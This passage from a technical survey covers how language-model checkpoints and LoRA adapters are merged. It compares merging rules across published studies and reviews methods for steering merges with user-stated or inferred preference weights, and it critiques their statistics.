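| DARE, one draw, then averaging | (0.40, −0.10, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.66 |
| Model Stock | (−0.04, 0.07, −0.18, −0.14) | 0.24 |

### LoRA factors and LoRA products

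Whether LoRA adapters are averaged or added, each adapter's two thin factor matrices, B and A, should be multiplied together before the products are merged.

Single numbers are enough to show why. Let one adapter have the factors (1, 3) and another (3, 1). Both products are 3, so the two adapters do exactly the same thing, and the average of the products is 3. But the averaged factors are (2, 2), whose product is 4. With the factors (1, 3) and (−1, −3), both products are again 3, while the averaged factors multiply to 0. For two adapters in general, the discrepancy is

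[(B₁ + B₂)/2][(A₁ + A₂)/2] − (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2 = −¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

It disappears if the adapters share one of the two matrices, for example because both were trained with the same frozen A. Otherwise it depends on how each training run happened to split its update between B and A, which does not affect what the adapter does.

For the same reason, trimming and sign election should be applied to the products. An entry in one factor can change sign without changing the adapter's behaviour, provided the other factor changes sign too. However, the average of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32, so it may not fit back into a rank-16 adapter. The simplest solution is to add the merged update to the base weights.

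### Twelve public checkpoints at a time

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the rules on checkpoints that were not prepared for merging. It used twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The selection was deliberately varied and included models for finance, theorem proving, home automation and several languages, as well as some whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse requests.

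For each model they drew 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, merged every subset with every rule, and also merged all twelve. They scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks, mostly knowledge and reasoning questions. Besides task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, they tested three rules that use the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. This decomposition splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. TSV-Merge keeps each expert's strongest directions and makes them orthogonal across experts. Iso-C gives every direction of the summed update the same strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak directions of an update that another rule has computed.

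The table gives averages over the four models. The first number in each cell is the share of merges that beat the base model, and the second is the mean change in accuracy from the base.

| Checkpoints merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 53%, +0.02 | 23%, −4.52 | 22%, −1.41 | 33%, −0.47 |
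| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 | 77%, +0.06 | 58%, −2.55 | 22%, −1.75 | 30%, −1.23 |
| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 | 82%, +0.09 | 63%, −0.37 | 8%, −2.04 | 12%, −1.97 |
| 8 | 100%, +0.87 | 85%, +0.17 | 82%, +0.10 | 86%, +0.43 | 17%, −2.00 | 10%, −2.70 |
| 10 | 100%, +0.93 | 80%, +0.17 | 80%, +0.11 | 98%, +0.89 | 7%, −2.14 | 0%, −3.73 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 100%, +0.13 | 100%, +1.07 | 0%, −2.36 | 0%, −5.36 |

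In Hitit and colleagues' tests, task arithmetic was the only rule that beat the base model in every merge of six or more checkpoints, though its gains were usually under one percentage point. The paper calls the changes relative, but its accuracy tables are only consistent if they are percentage points. On Llama 3B, the share of task arithmetic merges that beat the base rose from 20% with two checkpoints to 80% with four and 100% with six or more. Three quarters of the individual checkpoints scored below their own base model, and the average checkpoint lost 1.1 points, which makes this result more impressive.

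The percentages are based on less data than they appear to be. Merging all twelve checkpoints gives only one merge per model, so TIES's 75% means three out of four. The 15 merges of ten checkpoints are far from independent, because any two subsets of ten drawn from twelve share at least eight checkpoints.

### What "task arithmetic" meant in that study

The winning merge in Hitit and colleagues' study was a uniform average of twelve checkpoints, which applied each update at one twelfth of its strength. The appendix shows that they used the merging toolkit mergekit with its default normalisation, which divides the sum of the task vectors by the total of the coefficients. With equal coefficients and λ = 1, this gives a plain average. The main text instead defines task arithmetic as a sum of task vectors and sets every coefficient to 1, which would apply all twelve updates at full strength.

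With normalisation, which divides λ by the number of checkpoints, accuracy on the merge of all twelve stayed flat for any λ from 0.1 to 1.9 and dropped only at λ = 10. Without it, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose within the ordinary range. The two results agree, since λ = 10 divided among twelve checkpoints gives each a coefficient of 0.83, close to the coefficient of 1 in a full sum. Task arithmetic in its original form, which does not normalise, would have severely reduced the accuracy of these merges at full strength.

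The task vectors help explain the flat stretch. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities near zero. (The highest, 0.52, was between two versions of Llama 8B.) Averaging such vectors gives a small update, so the merged model stays near the base. The low similarities also explain why Model Stock had little effect. With twelve checkpoints and a typical cosine of 0.01, t is about 0.11, so the rule moves only about a ninth of the way from the base to the average, which is already close to the base.

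TIES scored slightly above the base model on average, but only because Hitit and colleagues ran it at λ = 0.1. Its accuracy fell steadily as they raised λ to 1.9, whatever share of the entries they kept. They suggest that trimming removes the small entries that would otherwise average out, while the sign election stops the large ones from cancelling, so the update grows in directions that don't reflect any shared skill.

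Another possible explanation is that the merge divided by the number of agreeing experts. Their formula for TIES divides by the number of models, which should keep the step close in size to the step from averaging, yet they report long steps even at moderate coefficients. With division by the number of agreeing experts, an entry that survives in only one of twelve experts would enter at full strength instead of one twelfth, and λ = 0.1 would roughly undo the difference.

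The choice of settings also makes this a weak test of TIES. Hitit and colleagues chose λ and the share of entries to keep (10%) by merging all twelve checkpoints and scoring the results on the evaluation benchmarks, then used the same settings for every merge size. The chosen λ was the smallest they tried. If the software divided by agreeing experts, a merge of two checkpoints received a tenth of each surviving entry, whereas averaging gives half, so TIES had little chance to improve or worsen the results there.

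Hitit and colleagues report that task arithmetic beat the best single checkpoint on three of the four models when it combined four or more checkpoints. But in the same table, between 17% and 75% of the individual checkpoints, depending on the model, also beat the "best" one. That is impossible if it really was the best, so the comparison with the base model is more reliable.

The benchmarks test general ability rather than steering, and the study doesn't report whether the merged model kept the finance model's knowledge or the altered refusals. If a model fine-tuned for tone is merged at a twelfth of its strength, it might well have no noticeable effect on tone, even if the merged model scores a point higher on science questions.

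In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues took three maths and three medical checkpoints for each of the two Qwen models and compared a merge of all six with merges of each trio. On the 8B model, the joint merge did about as well as the separate ones under every rule. On the 4B model, the gaps were larger for Iso-C and Subspace Boosting. They conclude that separate domains combine well and that unstructured mixtures cause the problems. However, the experiment only compared merges with each other, so it doesn't show how much of each expert's skill either kind of merge retained.

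### Experts trained for separate tasks

MergeBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, compares merging rules by how much of the experts' performance the merged model keeps. They merged experts in instruction following, maths, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, built on Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tuned each rule's settings on validation tasks. The score is the merged model's result on each task divided by the matching expert's result, averaged over the five tasks.

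Task arithmetic and TIES ranked in the middle of the eight methods compared, and DARE tended to rank lower, especially on the larger models. He et al. suspect that DARE's random deletions are the cause. Two versions of Localize-and-Stitch, which copies only a small region of each task vector into the base model, ranked highest. One version trains a mask to find the region, and the other takes the largest entries. The comparison and Localize-and-Stitch have the same lead author, so this result deserves an independent test. RegMean, which weights the experts using their activations on training examples, was competitive on the small models. The comparison did not include SLERP or Model Stock.

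The starting model mattered at least as much as the merging rule. On raw pretrained models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, the best methods reached about 80% of the experts' performance. On raw models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, merging methods consistently exceeded 90%, as they did on instruction-tuned models.

These percentages flatter merging, because the base model already scores something on every task. In Lee, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, the base model's own score was about 82% of the experts' on Flan-T5-base, a small language model. TIES with its default settings fell below that line with six experts, so a merge that kept four fifths of expert performance had gained nothing at all. (The paper presents a rival method, which removes the weak directions of each update before averaging.)

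TIES preserved knowledge outside the five tasks well. When He and colleagues tested general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, merged models forgot less if the coefficients were small or the rule kept only the largest entries. DARE, which deletes entries at random, preserved less of the base model's knowledge. Models trained on all the tasks together generally did better on those tasks than the merged models, but often lost more elsewhere.

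TIES and DARE also took the longest to run, because each has two settings to search and every trial needs a new merge and evaluation. Plain averaging needs no search.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. He and colleagues tuned the rules on clean, separate experts and measured the skills those experts were trained for, and TIES performed about as well as task arithmetic. Hitit and colleagues fixed the settings, merged whatever models the public repository offered and measured general accuracy, and TIES gained almost nothing. The choice of rule may hardly matter for bigger models, since *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2025) reports that different merging methods behave very similarly at larger scales.

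### What speaks for each rule

Plain averaging is the merging rule to try first. It needs no tuning and has the best record for merging many unfamiliar checkpoints. But each checkpoint's effect shrinks as more are added, so averaging is better suited to making a general model slightly better than to giving it a particular trait.

Task arithmetic is the natural default for steering with a few known experts. Each coefficient acts on one expert and can be negative, and the merged weights change smoothly as it changes. The method needs validation data and a cautious upper limit on the coefficients, because adding many experts at full strength can seriously degrade the model. It also helps to check whether the software normalises the coefficients, since with twelve experts a coefficient of 1 may mean 1 or 1/12.

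The case for TIES is strongest when the experts come from separate tasks, their task vectors have similar lengths and the base model's general knowledge must be preserved. TIES also does better in one situation where task arithmetic collapses, which is covered in the discussion of damage to performance. If the coefficients need to be adjustable, it is safer to trim and elect signs once and then vary the coefficients on the resulting vectors, so that the output changes smoothly.

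The case for the other rules is weaker. SLERP can set the size of the step for two task vectors when there is no data to tune λ, but neither large comparison tested it. DARE produces sparse updates, but it adds noise and a second setting to tune. Anyone who uses it for steering should reuse the same random deletions in every merge, so that only the coefficients differ. Model Stock has no coefficient for the user to choose, so it can't be used to balance attributes. It may still be useful for combining several training runs of the same expert before that expert enters the merge.

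## Combining preferences with weights the user states

Once the experts are trained and the merging rule is chosen, only the coefficients are left to set, and the most direct way is to ask the user. Someone who cares mostly about plain wording and a little about completeness might give these attributes weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the merge would use them as coefficients. Two research groups developed this idea for language models in 2023. Newer methods have overtaken their methods, but the early work shows when stated weights can be trusted.

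### One expert per reward

The standard way to balance several rewards is to fix the weights before training. With weights μ₁, …, μₙ that sum to one, reinforcement learning maximises the mixed reward

μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ

and every new set of weights needs another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, mixed the parameters instead of the rewards. They trained one expert on each reward alone, all from the same base model, and then took a weighted average of the experts, with coefficients chosen after training. With two rewards, two training runs produce a continuous line of models, and plotting both rewards for each model gives a curve. Ideally this curve is the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which neither reward can rise without the other falling. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues compared their curve with one they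 got by retraining on many different mixed rewards.

The researchers' clearest language test used LLaMA-7B, which is small and old by present standards, to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual agreement with the source. The researchers measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Merging, which used only two training runs, had an area of 0.367 on news articles, about 8% worse than the 0.340 for retraining. On Reddit posts, its area was 1.176, about 1% better than the 1.186 for retraining.

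In one published sample, the completeness expert's summary of an article about mob violence in Malawi mentioned the killing of suspected vampires and the reaction of the UN and the US embassy. As the coefficient moved towards the factual expert, these details dropped out, until the summary reported only "widespread panic and death". A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer that could be wrong, so putting weight on accuracy may partly favour vagueness.

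The other language tasks were easier tests, because all their reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and their scores were probably similar most of the time. Merging did worse when the rewards conflicted. In image captioning, retraining beat merging for one such pair of metrics, and Rame and colleagues expect merging to work poorly when rewards are fully opposed, since the experts then end up far apart. They also found that adding a third model, trained on an equal mix of two captioning rewards, improved the curve, so the original curve was not quite the true front.

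### When the stated weights are the right coefficients

A simple model of the rewards shows when a user's weights should double as coefficients. Suppose there are two experts, θ₁ and θ₂, each at the peak of its own reward, and both rewards are quadratic along the line between them. Let Δ₁ be the amount by which reward 1 falls when expert 2 replaces expert 1, and Δ₂ the fall in reward 2 for the opposite swap. If λ is the coefficient of expert 2, then

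R₁ = R₁(θ₁) − λ²Δ₁

R₂ = R₂(θ₂) − (1 − λ)²Δ₂

Halfway along the line, each reward has lost only a quarter of its Δ, which is why the curve bulges above a straight line between the experts. If the user gives reward 2 a weight of μ and reward 1 a weight of 1 − μ, the best coefficient is

λ = μΔ₂ / [(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂]

Rame and colleagues derive this formula in a proof. For any μ strictly between 0 and 1, it gives λ = μ only if Δ₁ = Δ₂. They also consider many rewards, where each reward falls from its peak at a rate ηᵢ that is the same in every direction. The best coefficients are then proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so they match the weights μᵢ only if the rates are equal.

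A difference in the rewards' units alone can break this condition. Suppose a clarity score runs from 0 to 10 and falls from 8 to 6 when the correctness expert replaces the clarity expert, while a correctness score runs from 0 to 1 and falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in the opposite swap. With weights of one half each, the formula gives the correctness expert a coefficient of only 0.2, because clarity falls by 2 points and correctness by only 0.5. A user who asked for an even balance probably did not want that. Dividing each reward by its Δ makes both falls equal to 1, so the stated weights become the right coefficients. This requires no training, only four measurements to get each expert's score on each reward.

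The formula also assumes that training has reached the peak of each reward. Reinforcement learning often stops before then or penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. If both rewards change linearly between the experts, so does any weighted sum of them, and the best coefficient is 0 or 1 for nearly every choice of weights. The best merge may then lie off the line between the experts, with coefficients that sum to more than one.

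Even the best merge on the line between two experts may score below the best possible model. Rame and colleagues give an upper bound on this gap for quadratic rewards whose curvatures differ by at most a factor M in any direction. If two equally weighted rewards are each 1 for the expert trained on that reward and 0 for the other expert, the halfway merge scores 0.75. The best possible model then scores at most 0.78 if M is 2, and at most 0.92 if M is 10.

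Some preferences, such as "as short as possible, provided it is correct", set a threshold that no pair of weights can express. For these, it is better to try a range of coefficients on held-out examples and keep the merge that best meets the requirement. The same approach is better for users who cannot put numbers on what they want, unless someone infers the weights from their choices.

Rame and colleagues tested λ = μ in captioning and found it close to the best coefficient. However, both metrics measured word overlap with reference captions, so this was an easier test than weighting attributes as different as correctness and tone.

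### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied merging to attributes that a reader would notice in an explanation. They started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and defined six preferences in three opposed pairs:

- expertise: an answer that a primary school pupil could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could;
- informativeness: a concise answer, or one with all the background;
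- style: a friendly and witty answer, or an unfriendly one.

A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts to suit one preference, and GPT-4 picked the answer that fitted it better. Jang and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and on comparisons with neutral and opposed answers. They then trained a LoRA expert for each preference with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The preferences form three opposing pairs. A user picks one side of each, which gives eight possible combinations, and the merge averages the three matching experts. Each preference was either on or off, so the experiment did not test graded weights such as 70:30.

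The main baseline was prompted multi-objective training, which trains one model on all eight combinations, with the three preferences written into the prompt, to maximize the average of their rewards. The other baselines were Tulu-7B with no preferences, Tulu-7B with the preferences in its prompt, ordinary RLHF for general quality, and supervised training on the answers GPT-4 picked.

The test used 50 open-ended prompts. The judge compared each pair of answers on each of the three preferences separately, and the answer that won on more preferences won the comparison. The win rates exclude ties. GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240.

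| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 | Average win rate, people | People, recomputed from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% | 54.2% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.49% | 58.70% | 57.2% |
| Supervised training | 52.99% | 52.20% | 57.5% |
| Preferences in the prompt only | 51.68% | 44.74% | 47.4% |
| No preferences | 44.04% | 42.36% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% | 42.6% |

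The soup came first under GPT-4 and second under the human judges. Some of the paper's human win rates don't match its own counts of wins and losses, so the last column gives rates recomputed from the counts. By those rates, the soup is third, and supervised training and prompted training are nearly tied for first.

The direct comparison between the soup and prompted training is also inconclusive. GPT-4 gave the soup 174 wins and 154 losses, while the crowdworkers gave it 67 wins and 86 losses. If every decided comparison were a coin toss, a gap at least as large as GPT-4's would occur more than a quarter of the time, and one at least as large as the crowdworkers' about one time in seven. The same 50 prompts recur in every combination, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Merging separately trained experts therefore seems to have roughly matched training one model on all the combinations.

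Two design choices favour the trained methods. Jang and colleagues picked the checkpoints that earned the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the final evaluation. This probably inflates the results of the reinforcement-learning methods relative to the untrained baselines, though it matters less when comparing the soup with prompted training. GPT-4 also both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the evaluation partly measures how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences.

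Personalisation also reduced general helpfulness compared with ordinary RLHF, which came first when GPT-4 judged only which answer was better in general. The soup, prompted training and supervised training were all about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B. Prompting Tulu-7B with the preferences, without training, did clearly worse.

The main test also did not score whether the answers were true. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one merged model gave a simple, informative and sassy reply, as requested, but falsely added that the ancient Greeks and Romans used bananas to send love letters.

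### Twenty experts or 1,024 combinations

The strongest argument for the soup was that it requires few trained models. With n two-way preferences, 2n experts cover all 2ⁿ combinations, so ten preferences need only 20 experts to cover 1,024 combinations. Adding a new option requires one more expert.

Jang and colleagues tested this by adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new experts for the soup and retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soup won 59.06% of the decided comparisons, up from 53.04% with eight combinations. One possible reason is that the prompted model was trained less on each combination. If it again saw the 10,000 prompts only once, each combination received about 625 of them instead of 1,250. Human judges did not assess this round.

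The figure of 1,024 counts combinations of preferences, not training runs. Prompted training produces a single model, which might handle combinations it never saw. The low number of experts doesn't guarantee that large merges work. Jang and colleagues never merged more than three experts at once, and averaging ten would dilute each one much further.

### Mixing the experts' outputs

An alternative is an ensemble, which mixes the experts' predictions instead of their parameters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, did this with the same six preferences, the same 50 prompts and new experts trained from Tulu-7B. A token is the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. For three experts, the probability of each possible next token is

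p = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the experts' own probabilities. A separate network of 160 million parameters reads the prompt, the preferences and the text so far, and sets the α values afresh for every token. The mixture can therefore favour the witty expert at a point where a joke fits and the concise expert elsewhere. A merged model applies the same coefficients throughout.

Reinforcement learning trains the small network while the experts stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues used another method to put the rewards on a common scale, converting each one into the estimated probability that an answer beats a reference answer on that preference.

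With GPT-4 as judge, the average win rates were 62.00% for the trained mixture, 60.93% for multi-objective training, 55.90% for the soup and 54.47% for prompting alone. Head to head, the soup beat prompting alone only 51.34% of the time. The soup also had the preferences in its prompt, so merging added very little to prompting. These rates depend heavily on the setup: Tulu-7B without any preferences averaged 19% here, against 44% in the study by Jang and colleagues.

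The trained mixture's lead is doubtful. Its reported win rate against prompting is 61.13%, but prompting's reported win rate against it is 46.44%, and the two should add up to 100%. Using the second figure for each such pair lowers the mixture's average to 59.4%, slightly below that of multi-objective training.

Mixing outputs with fixed, equal weights averaged 56.45%, almost the same as the soup. This fits Rame and colleagues' result that mixing the parameters of two close experts is nearly equivalent to mixing their outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. The improvement in Zhou and colleagues' method therefore seems to come much more from changing the weights with the context than from mixing outputs.

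Output mixing has the usual running cost of an ensemble, and it needs memory for every expert. In return, the experts can have different architectures and can even sit behind a commercial interface, as long as it reveals the token probabilities and the vocabularies match. Zhou and colleagues also point out that one set of merged weights can serve only one combination at a time, whereas the same few experts can serve a batch of users with different preferences. LoRA weakens this objection. A server can run the shared base model once and add each adapter's output with the user's own coefficient:

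W₀x + λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x

This is exactly what the merged layer would compute, with no need to store a merged copy for each user.

### Pareto Merging

Soups must keep every expert in storage so that they can make a new merge for each new set of weights. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, keep one merged model and a small adjustable part:

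θ(μ) = θ₀ + Σₖ λₖτₖ + Σₖ μₖMₖ

The first two terms are an ordinary merge that stays fixed. Each Mₖ is a low-rank matrix for one task, and these matrices share most of their parameters. Training draws random preference weights and adjusts the matrices to suit them, concentrating on the task with the largest weighted loss. This objective can reach trade-offs where the Pareto front curves inwards, which minimising a weighted sum of losses would miss. The method needs no labelled data because the loss is either the distance to each expert or the uncertainty of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled examples.

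Chen and Kwok merged two image classifiers based on CLIP into a model with 114.0 million parameters, compared with 226.7 million for a rewarded soup, and it offered better trade-offs. They also merged eight classifiers, giving one task at a time half of the total weight. Accuracy on the favoured task averaged 71.0%, compared with 69.1% for plain task arithmetic.

The gains were larger on top of AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients from unlabelled data. Average accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.9% with equal weights and to 85.5% when each task in turn had priority, so most of the gain did not depend on preferences. Giving priority to texture recognition lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 64.0%. The 2024 version tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. It is also unclear what would replace the uncertainty measure for an attribute such as tone, since a model can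 be confident in a response whether or not it is polite.

### What has replaced the soups

Some later methods still merge expert models but train the experts differently. Bone Soups (2025) trains each expert on a skewed mixture of the rewards, such as 70:30, and corrects the merge coefficients for the skew. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) also trains each expert on a biased mixture, so that the task vectors are compatible before the merge. Other methods change how the merge coefficients are set. *MAPES* (2026) derives them from preference-training signals, while *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) varies them by context and layer.

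The bigger change is to train a single model for all the weights a user might state. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does this with a method named MAESTRO. The prompt states the weights, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning rewards answers according to them. During training, an adversary shifts the choice of weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst.

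Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B with BeaverTails, a set of questions, many about harmful topics. In the table, covered area measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's trade-offs dominate, so larger is better. The worst-served score is a method's weighted reward at the preference it handles worst.

| Method | Covered area, harmless and helpful | Covered area, humorous and helpful | Worst-served score, harmless and helpful | GPU hours |
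|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

Retraining separately for eleven sets of weights took 101.94 GPU hours. MAESTRO trained on weights drawn from a continuous range, so its training could not have covered every combination. This weakens the earlier argument that a prompted model must be trained on all 1,024 combinations. Training was still essential, because putting the same weights into the base model's prompt barely changed its responses.

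On a summarisation task, MAESTRO only matched Bone Soups on covered area, and Bone Soups did better on the preference each method served worst. The comparison may also understate Bone Soups, because Lee and colleagues ran it without its extrapolation step. They left the step out because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. All the scores come from reward models rather than people, but MAESTRO stayed ahead on the harmless and helpful pair when different reward models rescored the answers.

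Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, show that the weakness of soups comes less from merging the experts than from training them separately. Their method, LambdaMix, has one LoRA adapter per reward and adds up the adapters using the user's weights, as a soup does, but it trains them together. Each training step draws a set of weights, generates answers with that mixture of adapters, scores the answers on every reward and updates the adapters according to the same weights.

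On four more recent models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, LambdaMix covered more area than every merging method on two tasks: helpfulness against harmlessness, and correct maths against following instructions on format, length or wording. LambdaMix used one training run of 32,000 answers, while merging needed two runs and 64,000 answers. The stored adapters were the same size.

A control experiment supports the explanation. On Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the range of weights. When Karouzos and Aletras fixed either the adapter mixture or the reward weights during training, it varied by less than 0.14. However, simple interpolation of separate experts remained competitive at some settings on a third task, rewriting comments to remove personal clues.

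The maths task most resembles a user's choice between a correct explanation and one in the requested form. On the 27-billion-parameter model, raising the weight on correctness steadily increased accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. An answer counted as correct only if it appeared in a specially marked block, so some low accuracy scores may reflect missing markers rather than arithmetic errors.

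Weights that control average scores may not control the scores of a single answer. On one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8 as weight shifted from harmlessness to helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras also warn that users could turn harmlessness down, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary.

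Merging separately trained experts is still useful when the experts already exist and joint training is impossible, or when someone wants to add a preference without retraining the rest. For a developer who knows the attributes in advance and can do one training run, the 2026 results favour training for the whole range of preference weights from the start.

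## Working out a user's weights from choices and examples

A soup of experts needs a coefficient for each expert. Few people could say whether they want plain wording weighted at 0.6 or 0.7, but most could read two explanations and pick the one they prefer. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn such choices into coefficients with a method they call Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM). Other methods learn the coefficients from a user's past writing or decisions.

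### From choices to coefficients

Like Rewarded Soups, BPM needs one expert per reward. It also needs a scoring function for each reward. The user compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the method then takes five steps.

1. Standardise the rewards. Subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both estimated on separate examples, to put all the rewards on one scale.
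2. Form the contrast. Subtract answer B's standardised scores from answer A's, then divide by the largest difference in absolute size. The result is a list of numbers, d, between −1 and 1.
3. Model the choice. The probability that the user picks A is σ(w·d/τ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The weights w are non-negative and sum to one. The temperature τ is low for a user who follows the weights consistently and high for one whose choices are close to coin tosses.
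4. Set a prior. BPM uses a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which covers all possible sets of weights and gives every reward the same expected weight. The temperature has its own prior.
5. Update and average. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choices, which gives the posterior distribution. BPM uses the posterior mean of the weights directly as the merge coefficients.

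Suppose answer A is two standard deviations better than B on clarity and one standard deviation worse on completeness. The contrast d is (1, −0.5). For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.5, w·d is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.1, so this user picks A with probability σ(1.1), or about 0.75. A user with the opposite weights, 0.3 and 0.7, would pick A with probability 0.48.

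If these were the only two possible sets of weights and both were equally likely at the start, choosing A once would raise the probability of the first set from 50% to 61% and move the posterior mean from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.46). With no choices, BPM returns the uniform merge.

Two features of the method limit what it can learn. The division in step 2 discards the size of the difference, so a pair that differs by (0.02, −0.01) counts as much as one that differs by (2, −1). Each comparison also constrains the weights in only one direction. With 29 rewards there are 28 independent directions, so after ten choices at least 18 of them are still determined only by the prior.

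### Tests on simulated readers

Shen and colleagues trained 29 LoRA experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing short stories. The base models had 2 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the users were larger language models prompted with a description of a persona, such as an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion first or a children's librarian who wants clear, familiar language. The main tests used six personas for summaries, six for captions and seven for stories.

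Each persona judged every pair in both orders, and only consistent choices counted towards the total, so 100 choices took more than 100 pairs. The same persona then compared the finished models on new inputs. The table shows how often BPM won, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Each cell gives the result for 100 choices, then for 500.

| BPM's opponent | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
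|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7%, 88.4% | 77.1%, 78.7% | 64.3%, 76.1% |
| Base model | 76.8%, 76.7% | 74.6%, 76.4% | 71.3%, 81.4% |
| Base model prompted with principles inferred from the choices | 63.9%, 73.2% | 50.2%, 60.3% | 52.0%, 61.0% |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4%, 43.9% | 44.7%, 45.4% | 43.4%, 46.3% |
| DPO for each persona | 37.9%, 57.6% | 7.9%, 16.0% | 36.1%, 49.0% |

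BPM beat the uniform merge on all three tasks, with gains from as few as 10 choices. The gains also appeared with summary experts trained by other methods, including DPO. But the percentages exaggerate the margin because they leave out many verdicts. On stories, 35% of the verdicts in the 100-choice comparison changed when the order of the pair changed. If every undecided pair counts as half a win, BPM's scores against the uniform merge at 100 choices fall to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%.

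At 100 choices, training a separate model for each persona with DPO on the same choices clearly beat BPM, winning about 92% of the decided comparisons on captions. One likely reason is that most of the caption rewards measured overlap with reference captions or the correct naming of objects, while one persona wanted evocative prose. Mixing those experts can't reliably produce a quality that none of them was trained for. DPO learns from the answers themselves and can pick up anything that separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

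With 500 choices, BPM caught up with DPO on stories and did slightly better on summaries, but it still did much worse on captions. The summary result depends heavily on the judge. On one set of 500 choices, BPM's win rate against DPO was 55.4% with the original judge and 83.3% with GPT-5-mini.

Prompting was also competitive. A language model read the choices and wrote principles that would explain them, and the base model received these as instructions. With 100 choices, this method did about as well as BPM on captions and stories, without using any experts.

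Maximum likelihood uses the same choice model as BPM but drops the prior and takes the single set of weights that best fits the choices. Personas often preferred the resulting merges to BPM's. BPM uses the posterior mean, which is the best estimate of the weights in terms of squared error but doesn't necessarily produce the best merged model. If (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) were equally plausible given the choices, the posterior mean would be (0.5, 0.5), which suits neither kind of user. With few choices, this averaging keeps BPM near the uniform merge.

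BPM's coefficients varied less than the maximum-likelihood ones between samples of 100 choices. This is a modest advantage, since the uniform merge never varies. BPM also gives an interval for each weight, scaled by the temperature. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. But the simulations drew the true values from BPM's own prior. Intervals from the prior alone contained those values just as often and were slightly narrower, so 10 or 25 choices had added little information to BPM's intervals.

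### Did the merges follow the personas?

For each task, Shen and colleagues chose two pairs of contrasting personas and had both members of a pair judge the same outputs. Every persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices. Length and reading difficulty did not fully explain these preferences. Among stories matched on both, the librarian persona preferred the librarian's model to the literary editor's in all 33 decided comparisons, while the editor persona preferred the librarian's model in only 3 of 34.

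However, one of the six preference reversals depended on the wording of the judges' descriptions. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, a hospital ward clinician's model won only 34.5% of the decided comparisons. The other five reversals survived.

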